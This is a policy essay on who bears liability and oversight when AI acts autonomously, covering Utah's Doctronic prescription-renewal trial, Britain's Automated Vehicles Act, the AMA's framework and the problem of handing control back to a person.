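Even if they are right about accuracy, removing the doctor might not reduce harm. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. Review improves accuracy only if

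*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

If the AI errs in 2% of cases and the doctor catches 30% of those errors, the doctor's review reduces total errors only if the doctor wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 160 correct decisions. Few doctors may be that precise, but this threshold counts every mistake equally. If a doctor wrongly holds up a repeat prescription, the patient may wait a few days for a blood test, whereas a wrong approval could cause a severe bleed. If a wrong approval does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the doctor could wrongly hold up to about one in eight correct renewals and still reduce total harm.

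### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI that makes a small medical decision, renewing prescriptions, without a human. A 2024 statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. In October 2025 the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement, which can be extended once by up to a year. Its text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows Doctronic's AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a treatment plan.

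The licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals, and relaxed parts of the telehealth law. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient, although medical boards normally hold the person who signs responsible. This protects the clinician only from discipline, so a patient could still try to sue.

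The patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

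Doctors review less as the trial proceeds:

- In Phase One, a doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
- In Phase Two, a doctor reviews each renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the AI has issued it.
- In Phase Three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of seeing none among all 1,250. The agreement also lists 192 drugs, so 250 patients would give very little evidence about most of them.

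In an April letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) rejected the request because a doctor was still checking every renewal. This was a good reason to continue Phase One, but it did not show that the later phases would be safe.

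### What the trial has found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the pilot's first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals and passed the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations, but wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 65. They thought the AI had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases.

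In Phase Three, nobody would check most of those 65 renewals. A 5–10% sample would include between three and seven of them, and the check would probably come after the patient had the drug. The 65 renewals would not necessarily cause injuries. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a patient could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

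The 91% agreement rate may also make the AI look more reliable than it is. The doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, and any who saw its recommendation before deciding may have shown automation bias. The state could test this by having some doctors question patients themselves and decide without seeing the AI's recommendation.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opposed requiring the AI to have access to a patient's full health record before it renews a prescription. It argued that emergency doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without one, so the requirement would hold the AI to a higher standard than them. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and document why any patient declined both.

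The officials conceded that a full record matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. They thought the drug list dealt with much of this problem because it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum they proposed requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, all of which were on the list. They also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The state later dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

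### Who would pay an injured patient in Utah

Under the agreement, injured patients keep their right to sue Doctronic. The company must also protect the two state agencies from claims arising from the trial, so the officials who relaxed the rules would not normally have to pay if the AI caused harm.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. That matters because, according to the May memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renewed monthly would have paid $24 in six months, so the cap would have been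 $200.

Officials proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice waiver and stop applying the cap to renewals in the trial. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but an injured patient should not have to win that argument first. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

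The price of a renewal shows how reliable the AI would have to be. If one renewal in 100,000 caused an injury costing $500,000, the expected damages would be $5 a renewal, more than Doctronic's fee. At one in a million, they would be 50 cents. The first two phases are far too small for anyone to distinguish these rates, so an insurer would have to set its premium largely by judgment.

In October 2026 Utah announced three more medical trials. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's trial, which also covers prescription renewals, has clearer liability provisions and independent evaluation. Nolla Health's AI can issue new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare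 Pilots* (2026) describes a system from Expect Fitness that assigns diagnosis codes and drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. A physical therapist initially reviews each plan.

Utah may soon replace these separate agreements with a general law. On 24 November the state's AI office published draft language for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft divides clinical AI into systems that assist a clinician, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A review would be meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it. The company would be liable as a healthcare provider and could not escape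 malpractice claims. Brian Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering "shared liability". The draft is more definite than that, but it does not by itself settle how the company and a supervising doctor would divide a payment. The office has asked for comments, and the language may change.

### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain has settled more of these questions for cars, although its main rules are not yet in force. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without anybody watching the road. They must set safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

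A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or tired. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious accidents per billion miles on average, and careful and competent ones cause 60. A self-driving car that caused 80 would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the standard. Delaying it could therefore lead to more deaths, although the public might be slower to accept a car that drove worse than a good driver.

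Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. It will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that this company must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to meet its duties. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation. If a vehicle can travel without anyone ready to drive, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

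Under the Act, a "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the car and in a position to take control, but is not controlling it. That person is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If it speeds, for example, the regulator pursues the company. The user must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. Prosecutors could not prosecute such a user as they did Uber's safety driver. Her job, however, was to watch the road, and the British immunity applies only to cars that nobody has to watch.

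An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, including an injured user. Victims do not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may limit or refuse payment to an owner who altered the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

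The insurer may find it hard to recover its money from the manufacturer, because it must claim in negligence or product liability and would face the same problems of proof as an injured patient. But it has lawyers, engineers and many similar accidents to study. If it still can't recover the money, motorists will pay through their premiums.

As of June 2026, much of the Act had not taken effect. The official text labels the user's immunity "prospective", which the Act's status page defines as never having come into force or having no set date for a change to take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that rules against tampering with self-driving software started on 1 January 2026. Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. From 7 January 2027, regulations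 covered in Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving, which should reduce the kind of confusion alleged in the Tesla case. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### Cars and prescriptions compared

| | Doctronic's trial in Utah | Authorised self-driving cars in Britain |
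|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Nobody automatically; the patient must bring a claim, probably against Doctronic and its insurer | The car's insurer |
| Who pays finally | Doctronic or its insurer if the claim succeeds; otherwise the patient | The manufacturer or another responsible party if the insurer can prove a claim; otherwise motorists through premiums |
| Standard before use | State approval of the drug list and safeguards, followed by comparison with doctors' decisions | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers |
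| What the injured person must prove | Probably a breach of the standard of care, and that it caused the injury | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |

The British approach is better for victims because their compensation does not depend on whether the car met the driving standard. A pedestrian injured by a car that is safer than any human driver will still be paid. In Utah, a patient injured by an AI that performed as well as a careful doctor might receive nothing.

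The British rule would be hard to apply to prescriptions, however. A collision usually has an obvious time and place, but sick people can get worse whatever their doctor does. Suppose 5,000 patients renew a blood thinner through an AI, and 100 would have a serious bleed within a year whoever renewed it. If the AI's mistakes cause five more bleeds, 105 patients have similar injuries. An insurer that paid all 105 would mostly be compensating people for the drug's ordinary risks. If it paid only those who could prove that the AI caused their bleed, most of the five might get nothing.

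A legislature could limit automatic payment to errors that are easy to identify, such as renewing a drug despite a recorded allergy or after the patient reported a sign of bleeding. Doctronic's agreement requires it to log each decision, so an insurer could often confirm such an error from the log. Patients with less obvious claims would still have to sue.

### The AMA's framework for AI that acts

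The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 offers a way to decide, before an accident happens, who should be responsible. Its central principle, which Kallur quotes, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A healthcare provider should therefore demand more evidence where a failure would do more damage, and revisit both the evidence and the AI's authority while monitoring the system.

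Doctronic should bear most of the responsibility for a bad renewal in Phase Three under the framework's four criteria for accountability (authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm). It designed the AI, holds the logs and can stop the system. The named prescriber has almost no control over the individual decision, so making that person pay would be hard to justify. A doctor who reviews a renewal in Phase One can still prevent the harm and should bear some responsibility. Utah's officials control the drug list and decide when each phase begins, but the agreement protects their agencies from the cost of a poor decision.

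The framework is harder to apply when its criteria point to different parties. A large AI laboratory may control the underlying model, while the company that builds the medical product knows more about the patients and a hospital decides how much to rely on the product. The framework does not weight the four criteria, so each party can stress the one that favours it. A contract could settle this in advance, but the injured patient would have no part in negotiating it.

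The framework is also in some tension with the AMA's other statements. If evidence can justify giving AI clinical authority, good enough evidence should eventually justify letting it act alone. But Whyte told the Los Angeles Times, as HealthDay reports, that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, and that he did not think they could meet the high standards this would require. The framework would be more useful if the AMA specified what evidence would change that view.

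### Handing control back to a person

The hardest cases are those in which the AI acts alone until it meets a problem and a person must then take over. Britain's Act addresses these with a "transition demand", a warning that the user must take control within a set period. The car must keep driving safely during that period and handle the situation safely if the user does not respond. The user's immunity generally ends when that period ends.

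The length of the period matters a great deal. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would have travelled between about 60 and 800 metres. They generally took longer when they had been doing something else, as self-driving cars are meant to allow. Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, so one who responds in three seconds may still not know what is in the next lane.

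Suppose the car gives its user ten seconds' warning of roadworks. If it hits a van after five seconds while still driving itself, the user should be immune from prosecution and the insurer must pay. If the user takes the wheel after six seconds and swerves into another car, the user is driving and would probably not have immunity for the swerve. But the insurer may still have to pay if the warning came too late, because the 2018 Act treats an accident that an automated car partly caused as one that it caused. The insurer could then seek the money from the manufacturer.

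The driver of the other car has good protection either way, because ordinary British motor insurance must also cover injuries to third parties. The exact moment of handover matters more to the user, who may face prosecution and may get no compensation for their own injuries if they alone caused the accident. It would be fairer to judge the user by what a careful driver could have done after looking up at that moment than as though they had been watching the road all along. If few careful drivers could have avoided the crash, the company that designed the warning should bear most of the responsibility.

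Medical AI often allows more time. A doctor who receives a case from Doctronic can call the patient or order a blood test. The patient may not run out of medicine in the meantime, because Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of many drugs, for up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The emergency supply is roughly equivalent to a car stopping safely, except when the drug has become dangerous.

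More time does not remove the problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, while taking away the routine practice that maintains their skills. A doctor who sees only the cases an AI could not handle may be less prepared for them. Emanuel and his co-authors cite this loss of skill as a reason to remove doctors, but it is also a reason not to make a doctor the only safeguard when the AI fails.

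The information passed on at handover also affects who should pay. Suppose a patient taking a blood thinner tells the AI about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The AI refers the case to a doctor because a blood test is missing, but its summary doesn't mention the stools. The doctor sees a normal test result and approves the renewal, and the patient has a severe bleed. The developer should answer for the omission. The doctor should share the loss only if a careful colleague would have asked about bleeding despite the reassuring summary and had time to do so. If Doctronic gave its doctors one minute per case, the company would also be responsible for that.
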